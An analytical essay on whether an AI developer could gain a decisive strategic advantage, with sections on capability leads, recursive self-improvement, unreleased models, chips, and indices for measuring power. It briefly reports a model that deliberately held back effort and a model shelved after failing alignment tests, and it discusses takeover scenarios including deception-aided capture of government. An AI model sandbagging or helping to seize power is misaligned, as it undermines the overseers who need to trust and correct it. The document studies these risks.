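A developer with a three-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. The gap in capability could grow from the first figure to the second if development sped up to monthly doubling as soon as a developer's models could do most AI research. The leader would reach that point first, and its capability would double three times over the next three months while the follower continued at the old speed. When the follower reached the same point, it would still be three months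 behind, but the leader would be 8 times as capable.

This example assumes that the follower speeds up on the same schedule and learns nothing from the leader. If the follower hires the leader's staff or studies its product, the three-month gap shrinks. The example also treats capability as a quantity that can double, but an eightfold advantage might mean eight times as many discoveries or slightly better answers to the same questions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen in a straight line instead of doubling, and Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lead stays at 3.5 points.

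### How large a lead would be decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, which an Effective Altruism Forum entry of the same name defines as superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". How much superiority that takes depends on how capable everyone else is, since a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. An agent with this advantage might also be too cautious or too decent to attempt domination, or might try and fail.

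Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single developer could gain such an advantage even if AI progressed gradually. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead in technology could probably have dominated the others. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and companies often have leads of that length.

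He later corrected his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader knows 10 things its rivals don't, and a typical laboratory picks up 10 new ideas a month, so the rivals are a month behind. If AI then speeds everyone up tenfold, the rivals pick up 100 ideas a month, and the same 10 ideas put them only three days behind.

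Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. When they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds, as in the arithmetic above. This is true only if each car moves under its own power. If the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and reads the other 90% in public research, that research acts like a wind that provides most of the acceleration for both cars, and the time gap shrinks dramatically.

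Whether a lead lasts depends heavily on how much of the world's progress happens inside the leading developer and stays there. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

### Companies without conflicting aims

Ideas leak mostly through employees, who change jobs, talk to friends and sell secrets. Bostrom wrote that an AI system might have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe, which would let it keep secrets longer than any company can.

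The cryptographer Wei Dai took this further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), which asks why companies stop growing when size brings so many savings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) His answer is that people have different aims. Managers have to check that staff are working, staff compete for promotion and departments hide bad news, and the resulting costs rise faster than the number of employees.

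A simple model shows how the costs of working together can limit a company's size. Suppose each employee adds $100,000 a year, and each pair of employees costs $20 a year in supervision, meetings and conflict. A company of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so profit peaks at about 5,000 people, after which each new employee costs more than they add. If copies of one AI, all loyal to the chief executive, cut the cost per pair to $2, the peak moves to about 50,000. With no cost per pair, this limit would disappear. Real companies don't need every pair to deal with each other, so the numbers are only an illustration.

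Dai saw no efficiency reason why one AI should not end up running the entire economy. He expected some governments to notice this, nationalise everything and put it under a single AI, and other countries would then have to follow or fall behind.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but doubted that it applied to companies, because antitrust law already stops monopolies from merging. He worried more about governments that voters could no longer control. Dai replied that the law forbids mergers that reduce competition, and a merger between monopolists in unrelated industries may not reduce it. Shah also said that the size and complexity of the plan, rather than anyone's selfishness, had slowed him down in large companies, and that loyal AI copies would still have to tell each other what they were doing. By the end of the exchange, Shah thought conflicting aims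 were the bigger problem, while Dai remained a little unsure.

Dai's mechanism would help every developer with good enough AI, so it explains how a leader could grow very large but not why there would be only one. It also needs AI workers that do as they are told, which is not guaranteed, as OpenAI found with a model that held back effort.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Recent leads in AI seem to have been short. In the index scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI took it in December, Google regained it in February 2026 and OpenAI retook it in March. Some of these changes are doubtful because several of the margins were small. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, for example, while the uncertainty on each score was about ten points wide. Even so, the scores give little sign that any developer was pulling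 away. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes of record-holder since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about one every four months.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap is less than two months of progress. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering, the skill that matters most directly for building the next model.

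Open-weight models show how soon a capability stops being exclusive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an average lag of about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Four months may understate the lag, because the gap was also 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

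Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated it at four to seven months in August. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

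Prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer three months behind the leader pays roughly twice as much for the same result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold of it due to better algorithms. The pace varies a great deal by test, and the paper cites estimates for individual mathematics tests that range from 3-fold to 24-fold.

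Falling prices make it hard to charge much for last year's model, but they are weaker evidence about who will have the best model next year, because the leader's costs fall too.

### Whether the loop has started

Google DeepMind looked for signs of AI self-improvement in its own work and reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to larger investment and more computing power.

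The share of code changes that the company's staff handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It will pass half in about three and a half years if it keeps rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, or in about 16 months if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Two measurements are too few to show which path the share is following, and half a year of test scores is too short to tell a 30% acceleration from chance. The report is good evidence that no explosion had begun by October, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

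Google's leaders have made much bolder claims in public. In the week the company released the report, its co-founder Sergey Brin described Gemini as a partner in building the next Gemini. In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed its models' recent leap in ability to recursive self-improvement. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he wants people to keep overseeing the process for fear of losing control. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect. One of the models he was promoting, Gemini 4 Neon, came out after the October report, so the effect may have grown since then. Alphabet also expects to spend about $205 billion this year on AI and other projects, and investors want to hear that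 the spending is producing results.

Even if Kavukcuoglu is right, his example is evidence against a lasting lead, because Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic and, by his account, self-improvement helped it catch up. He also told the *Financial Times* that people had been willing to change platforms when they saw something that worked better, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

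Other signs point towards a faster loop. Epoch AI estimated in October that the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use would cost them about twice as much each month at public prices. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. Epoch AI's estimate measures what goes into research rather than what comes out. The forecast comes from people whose employers are trying to make it true, although they do know what the unreleased models can do.

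### Models that outsiders never see

Comparisons of public models leave out models that developers have not released. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they sold. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but had already shelved it after poor results in alignment tests.

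If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release comes ten months after the developer first had that capability. Withholding a model also prevents rivals from catching up through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The top position in public tests could therefore change hands often while one developer stays ahead with an unreleased model. However, several leading developers seem to be holding models back, so a developer whose internal model is ahead of the public ones may not be ahead of its rivals' internal models.

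A company can also shorten its own lead by being cautious. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A six-week stop would halve a three-month lead, but the actual loss is probably smaller because smaller-scale research continues.

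### Chips and ideas

A lead might also rest on hardware, which companies can't copy by hiring a rival's engineers. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their rivals can be far behind. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts a major Chinese data centre at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

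*Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how such a lead could grow. The leader earns more from AI, spends the money on chips and uses them to make better models, which earn it still more. Its author simulated a leader and a follower 4,000 times and called the advantage decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and was still pulling away. This happened in between 40% and 60% of the runs. In nearly all of those, AI was improving AI, and the median time to a decisive advantage was about ten years. In 82 runs the leader gained a decisive advantage without AI improving AI, almost always by buying more hardware, and the median time was about 14.5 years.

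These percentages depend on the range of assumptions fed into the model, so they are not probabilities. The model also has only two sides, while a real follower could trade or ally with third countries.

A stock of AI chips also loses its value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that pace, half of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the last nine months. A leader that stops buying chips will soon have an ordinary share of the total, and a newcomer with enough money can build a large one. However, few newcomers have that much money, and the US government blocks sales of the best chips to China.

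Hardware may also matter less than the amount spent on it suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside figures fit his account. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with little more than a quarter of the computation used for the original GPT-4, and Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher.

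On balance, Kaplan's point counts against a lasting lead. Building a data centre takes years and billions of dollars, whereas a researcher can take a better training method to a new employer. If a few good ideas let Anthropic set records with modest computing power, the same ideas would let a much poorer competitor come close to those records. The conclusion reverses if the leader can keep its ideas secret, or if its AI finds new ones faster than rivals learn the old ones. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the developers with the most chips may keep having the most ideas.

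### From a lead to dominance

Dominating the world would take factories, energy, armed force and the consent or submission of many people, as well as good models. AI would speed these up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients, an AI that designs eight times as fast cuts the total from ten years to eight and a quarter. An eightfold lead in design speed therefore makes the developer about 1.2 times as fast overall. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that organisations adopt new tools slowly, which would further limit the benefit of a lead.

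A country could also fall behind economically while keeping up in AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes the ability to build the best models from the ability to use them across an economy, and from the power stations and data centres that run them. If every country could train an excellent model, the one with the most electricity and factories might still outgrow the others. China has shown it can build infrastructure on a huge scale, so export controls on chips might preserve America's lead in models but not its lead in wealth.

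So far, the government has had more coercive power than AI companies, as when Anthropic switched off two of its best models after an order from the Commerce Department in June 2026. Kokotajlo reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company could take over the government from inside without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and some deception, all improved by AI. That is more plausible than war, though it depends on officials and voters, who can be slow to persuade and whom others are also trying to influence.

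Even invaders with a very large technological lead have needed local help. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred Spaniards, steel weapons, guns and horses, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fought on his side, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

Rivals would also respond to a growing lead. In the *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulations, a follower that slowed the leader's research and data centre construction prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of the cases where the lead rested on hardware, even after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The same response worked in only 12% of the cases where AI was improving AI. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. A government would therefore need to know soon which kind of lead it was facing, and the most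 useful evidence may come from models that developers have not released.

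## Can power itself be measured?

Acting early against a growing lead requires a way to detect power before it becomes hard to take back. Market shares are the easiest figures to collect, but they leave out armies, laws, loyal staff and control over what people know. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure the power of states more fully, and a few researchers now want to do the same for AI companies.

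### The trouble with a single number

The best-known measure of state power is the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, explains that scholars use such aggregate measures to study broad patterns in how major powers behave, but that foreign-policy analysts misuse them to forecast whether a state will get its way.

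An average of this kind needs a common unit. Prices supply one for goods, so an accountant can add the value of an oil field to that of a factory. The political scientist David Baldwin points out in *Power and International Relations* that politics has no equivalent of money. He compares asking which state is most powerful overall to asking whether a golfer, a swimmer or a weightlifter is the best athlete.

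Compute and users have no common unit, so combining them into one measure of power requires choosing weights, and that choice can determine which company ranks first. Suppose one AI developer scores 80 for compute and 20 for users, and another scores 40 and 70. With equal weights, the second is ahead by 55 to 50. If compute counts for 70% of the total, the same scores put the first ahead by 62 to 49.

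Baldwin also warns against counting resources as if they were power. His 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics* discusses what he calls the paradox of unrealised power, in which a supposedly strong country fails to get its way against a weak one, as the United States did in Vietnam. The usual explanation is that the strong country used its resources badly. Baldwin thinks it more often had the wrong resources for the situation, like a good bridge hand in a game of poker. Nuclear weapons help to deter an attack, for example, but threatening voters with them would not help a candidate for mayor win an election.

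In February 2026, Anthropic's revenue allowed it to refuse the US defence department's terms. By June its revenue was much larger, but it did not help the company against the Commerce Department's order. An index based on revenue would still have rated the company more powerful in June than in February.

Baldwin still thinks several aspects of power can be measured once an analyst has said who is trying to get whom to do what: how likely the other side is to comply and how fast, how many issues are at stake, how large the threat or reward is, how much of a burden the attempt puts on each side, and how many other options the target has. Measures of market power cover only a narrow part of this list, while measures of dependence on cables, metals and chips mostly concern the target's options.

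Kitchen adds that even a sensible measure can go wrong if it relies on a proxy. Military spending rises with cost overruns and pensions, which add no fighting strength. Nigeria's national income grew by 89% overnight in 2014, when statisticians updated their method, but nobody thought the country's power had nearly doubled. A measure can also become a target. During the Vietnam War, the US defence department tracked enemy body counts as a sign of progress, with perverse effects on the military's behaviour. Kitchen would assess separately whether power is concentrated or dispersed in each field of competition.

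### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index for AI that tries to account for these warnings. They treat power as a relation between two actors, so a company has power only over particular others, such as a university, a ministry or its users. For each pair they would record Dahl's four dimensions of power (bases, means, scope and degree), the first actor's cost of exerting influence and the second's cost of complying. They would record each actor's power over the other separately.

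The dispute between the defence department and Anthropic involves two such relationships, one in each direction. The department's bases of power were a contract and the legal authority to label a supplier a risk, and its means was the threat to use both. The scope was the company's terms of use. The degree was about zero, because Anthropic kept its two exceptions, and the department's move to other suppliers took about seven months. Anthropic's base was a model already running on classified networks, and its means was refusal. The degree was low there too, since the department found other companies willing to accept its terms. Both would have appeared very powerful if measured by their resources.

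Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. That makes 12 relations and 72 entries. They suggest that the final index might split the technology sector into ten companies, which would make 156 relations and 936 entries. To decide what to count in each entry, they recommend the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, seeing a summary of the answers before each new round, until the answers settle. Anonymity matters more than usual here because some panel members would have power over others. For example, an academic may hesitate to contradict a company that funds the field.

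The index is still a design and has no scores yet. It covers only the first of the ten steps that the OECD recommends for building an index. The other nine include choosing data, handling missing data and testing how much the results depend on the weights.

Kim and colleagues' first impression is that the technology sector is gaining power over the other three groups. Their evidence is cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are changes in resources, so Baldwin's objection applies to the inference. Cheaper hardware and easy access to good models could also help the other groups, since universities benefit from both.

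The design would also miss the danger that concerns Forethought, which comes from the few people inside a company or a ministry who can give its AI systems orders. If one executive took control of the whole technology sector, the sector's power over government might not change. To detect this danger, the design would need much smaller groups.

One argument for an index is that people pay attention to simple numbers. Kim and colleagues cite the Human Development Index, which drew attention to health and education as well as income, and the index of market concentration that merger regulators use. A list of 936 entries would not attract the same attention, and a single total would bring back the problem of weights. Kim and colleagues plan to publish a summary, the detailed relations and a written report, though readers and journalists would probably remember the summary.

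In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. They map how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) flow among the four, without scoring any of them. They include AI systems because some already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement, but they do not claim that the systems are persons. Kim and colleagues measure only the people and organisations behind the systems. This is easier to apply, but it would miss a gradual loss of control in which no human group ends up in charge.

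Cen and colleagues come closest to producing actual scores. Their map of deals and partnerships can rank organisations by their position in the AI industry. Google comes first by number of ties, OpenAI if ties to well-connected organisations count for more, and Nvidia by the number of organisations within two steps downstream. TSMC ranks highest on a score for how far upstream an organisation is as a supplier, and the United States government ranks lowest because it buys AI and supplies hardly any. Yet the same government made Anthropic restrict its products in June, using a power to give orders that a map of who supplies whom leaves out.

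### Henry Ford and the heads of AI companies

The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, from April 2026, has the advantage of producing a ranking. For each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, its journalists chose the five people who did most to control and popularise it. They compared these people by their companies' peak revenue, jobs and market value, by their personal wealth, and by how firmly they controlled their companies, which the journalists judged themselves. They adjusted the figures for the size of the economy or population at the time, and describe the result as a best estimate.

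Henry Ford came first. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune worth about 1.5% of American GDP, but Ford employed 0.15% of the American population in 1925, equivalent to about half a million people today. Ford's family also owned the entire company after 1919. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came fourth, Elon Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta eleventh, mostly for businesses other than AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were all in the bottom half. The Economist says this is because their laboratories employ few people and none of them controls a company as Ford did.

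The first reason is a problem if AI makes people powerful by replacing workers. Suppose an index averages five scores out of 100, and a car maker gets 50 for revenue, 60 for jobs, 50 for market value, 80 for the owner's control and 50 for the owner's wealth. The company then replaces nine tenths of its workers with machines and sells as many cars as before. Its score for jobs falls to 6. Lower costs raise its profits, so its scores for market value and the owner's wealth rise to 60 each. The average falls from 58 to about 51, which indicates a loss of power even though a strike can no longer stop the owner.

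The number of jobs at a company shows both how many people the employer can give orders to and how many people can refuse them. So many of Henry Ford's workers quit in 1913 that he more than doubled the basic wage to $5 a day, and in 1941 a strike made him accept a trade union after years of resisting one. An automated company would have fewer people to command but also fewer who could refuse, and a single score for jobs cannot separate these two effects.

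Measures of national power have a similar flaw. *The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) argues that the standard indicators exaggerate the strength of poor countries with large populations, because they ignore the resources needed to support the population. Beckley's net measure predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over 200 years more accurately than the gross ones. A simple version multiplies a country's output by its output per person. The equivalent for companies would multiply revenue by revenue per worker. A company that kept its sales while cutting nine tenths of its staff would then score ten times as high, whereas a measure that counted staff as a sign of power would score it lower.

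That measure moves in the right direction, but a company could easily raise its score just by moving its staff to a contractor. It would be better to count the people whose refusal would stop the company, as the refusal of OpenAI's staff nearly did in 2023, but no public statistic records this.

The second reason, control, is easier to measure exactly. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) sort measures of power within networks into six families, one of which uses game theory to calculate how often an actor's vote is decisive. If four shareholders with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the votes join a proposal one at a time, the decisive one is whoever takes the total past 50%. Over all 24 possible orders, the holder of 40% is decisive in 10, the holders of 30% and 20% in 6 each, and the holder of 10% in 2, so by this measure the holder of 20% has as much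 power as the holder of 30%.

This calculation would change the position of Amodei, whom The Economist marked down for owning only a small stake in Anthropic. The seven founders' joint share gives them a majority of the votes on most matters, so together they are always decisive on those matters. If each founder has an equal say over that share, each is decisive one time in seven, however little stock they own. Formal votes are only part of control, though. OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days.

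### What experts can rate

No public figures exist for some kinds of power, so researchers have to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study that ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. In it, 272 experts considered 24 risks, including "power centralization". For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

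Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts rated power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5 for severity and put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% (margin of error 12% to 25%). They estimated that practical and affordable safeguards would lower the chance to 11%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

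The 18% covers more than the chance that a few people will rule everyone else. The study's definition of the risk includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits. Its threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion (about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year) or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert might have been thinking of a very costly cartel and another of a permanent dictatorship, and both would have put their points in the same category.

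The ranking of the risks also means little, because the differences between scores are far smaller than the uncertainty. Three risks scored 3.49, just above power centralisation. The experts rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise, and people who choose to study a danger tend to think it serious. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed most about risks with no past cases to learn from, and the study lists power centralisation among them.

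The exercise is still useful. The experts saw one another's reasons and could change their minds, so their remaining disagreement is probably real and not due to misread definitions. If the same people answered every year, changes in their ratings would give some evidence about events. But they rated how much harm might occur, which does not measure how much power anyone has now.

Experts' ratings are more reliable when they cover things that have already happened. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has built the leading measure of democracy from such ratings, and Kim and colleagues cite it as a precedent. V-Dem asks several thousand scholars and other specialists detailed questions about particular countries and years, such as whether journalists were harassed, and usually aims for at least five answers to each question. Because some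 experts are stricter than others, V-Dem also asks all of them to rate invented cases. A statistical model uses these ratings to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, and adjusts the answers.

V-Dem then combines the answers by a rule based on Dahl's theory of democracy. Its index of electoral democracy has five parts: elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the score is a weighted average of the parts, and the other half is their product. If a country scores 1 for elected officials and voting rights, 0.8 for each of the two freedoms, and 0.2 for clean elections, its weighted average is 0.70 but its product is only 0.13, so its final score is 0.41. Rigged elections therefore lower the whole score, as they should, because the right to vote is worth little without an honest count. An index of AI power would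 need a similar theory of which parts can make up for others.

Some of V-Dem's questions already concern the concentration of power. One is how far political power depends on wealth. Another is what share of the adult population belongs to groups that could endanger the regime by withdrawing their support, which is close to the ruling coalition of selectorate theory. If AI let governments do without their supporters, V-Dem's estimate of this share should start to fall, and researchers could compare it with V-Dem's long record.

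In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared V-Dem's recent expert scores with facts that need no judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign in those facts of the worldwide decline in democracy that the experts reported, and suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern autocrats undermine elections in ways that do not show up in simple counts. A similar dispute about AI companies would be harder to settle, because a specialist on an AI developer's unreleased models has to rely largely on what the developer discloses, while a specialist on Hungary can read its court rulings and election results.

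### Five measures, four cases

The table applies five measures to three historical cases and to AI. The last column combines data on OpenAI and Anthropic because neither is well documented on all five measures.

| Measure | Standard Oil, 1880 | East India Company, about 1780 | Britain's cables, 1914 | Leading AI developer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 90–95% of American refining | About a third of Asian trade | About ten times the length of Germany's network | At most 19% of use in one sample of programmers |
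| EU gatekeeper thresholds | Do not apply, since it sold a product | Do not apply, since it shut other English merchants out | Too few users | ChatGPT's search function has 159 million monthly EU users, against a threshold of 45 million |
| Substitutability | Rivals took about thirty years to cut its share to 70–75% | Nobody else could collect Bengal's taxes | Neutral cables at once, but Britain read the messages | About seven months for the US military to replace Anthropic |
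| Winning coalition | A few partners, with nine trustees from 1882 | 24 directors, and an army of about 50,000 | A government committee, cable crews and some 580 censors | On paper four of Anthropic's seven founders, in practice much of the staff |
| Reversibility | A court broke it up in 1911, but the owners stayed the same | Parliament needed from 1773 to 1858 | No law ended it; shortwave radio did, from the late 1920s | A government order took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days |

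Market share and reversibility differ most as measures of power in the case of the East India Company. Its share of Asian trade would have worried a modern merger regulator much less than Standard Oil's share of refining, but Parliament took 85 years to remove the Company from power. Its strength in 1780 came from taxes and soldiers, which trade figures don't measure.

The AI developer meets the gatekeeper thresholds, but the three historical cases do not. The thresholds were written for services that connect businesses with large numbers of consumers, so this result is weak evidence of which cases were dangerous. Britain's cables served hardly any ordinary people in 1914, but they gave one government access to much of the world's correspondence.

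Market share and switching time measure different things. The AI developer's modest market share means that customers have alternatives, while the switching time of seven months is how long a large organisation with secret data and special software needs to move to one. A programmer with a few lines of code can switch within days. Because substitutability varies among a company's customers, an investigator would have to measure it separately for each important group.

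The size of the winning coalition depends on whether one counts only the people with formal authority or everyone whose cooperation matters. The formal group was small in all four cases, so it hardly distinguishes them, but the larger group varied widely. One ship's crew could cut Germany's cables in the Channel in a few hours, while reading the world's telegrams took hundreds of censors. The East India Company needed a mostly Indian army, and a rebellion by part of that army ended the Company's rule.

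A measure of reversibility has to specify who would do the reversing. The US government could take Anthropic's models off the market in June because the company obeyed. Nobody has tested what would happen if a developer refused, or if the government itself were misusing the models. Ordinary people have fewer ways to reverse power than a government does. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), on human rights in the European Union, argues that concentrated power is worst for people who cannot understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change provider or obtain a review. By that standard, someone denied a loan by an automated system may face power that is harder to reverse than anything the Commerce Department faced.

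### Which measure moves first

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. Standard Oil's market share was an early warning, but the institutions needed to act on it were missing. The company's share of American refining had reached a third by 1873, already more than the 30% that today's merger guidelines treat as suspect. Congress passed no antitrust law until 1890, and the Supreme Court did not order the company's break-up until 1911.

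The rapid growth of the East India Company's army after 1750 and its yearly payments to the Treasury from 1767 were better signs of its power than its trade figures, which would have given no warning. Once the British state relied on that money, it had a reason not to act against the company. The comparable sign today would be a government that draws a large part of its revenue from a few AI companies, or cannot run its offices without them.

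Germany knew well before 1914 that it depended on British cables, because it had looked for substitutes and found none that were good enough. It started paying for radio stations around 1908, but six years was not enough time to build an adequate replacement. Measuring substitutability can therefore give early warning of dependence, as long as the measure includes how long a substitute would take to develop and not just whether one exists.

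Reversibility usually can't be measured early enough to serve as a warning, because nobody knows how hard a position is to reverse until someone tries. Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games and stress tests, which show how much a strong position helps in practice and how others react to it. Governments could run similar tests for AI. For example, an agency could move a small part of its work to another supplier every year and record how long it took. If the time rose from seven months to two years, officials would know that their supplier was gaining power over them, even if its prices and market share had not changed.

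The size of the practical coalition is the measure closest to what Forethought and 80,000 Hours fear, and it may change quickly. On recent trends, the share of code changes that Google DeepMind's staff hand over completely to AI could pass half in as little as 16 months. The FTC's case against Meta took nearly five years to reach a ruling, so a regulator that treated this share as a warning and sued immediately would probably still be waiting for a judgement when most of the work no longer needed a person. Only a faster response, like the Commerce Department's order in June, could come in time, but a would-be ruler might also want to use such orders.

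Only the companies can supply the data for this measure. Regulators can estimate market shares using information from customers and competitors, but only the developer knows how much of its work still needs people. Google DeepMind could stop publishing its figure at any time.
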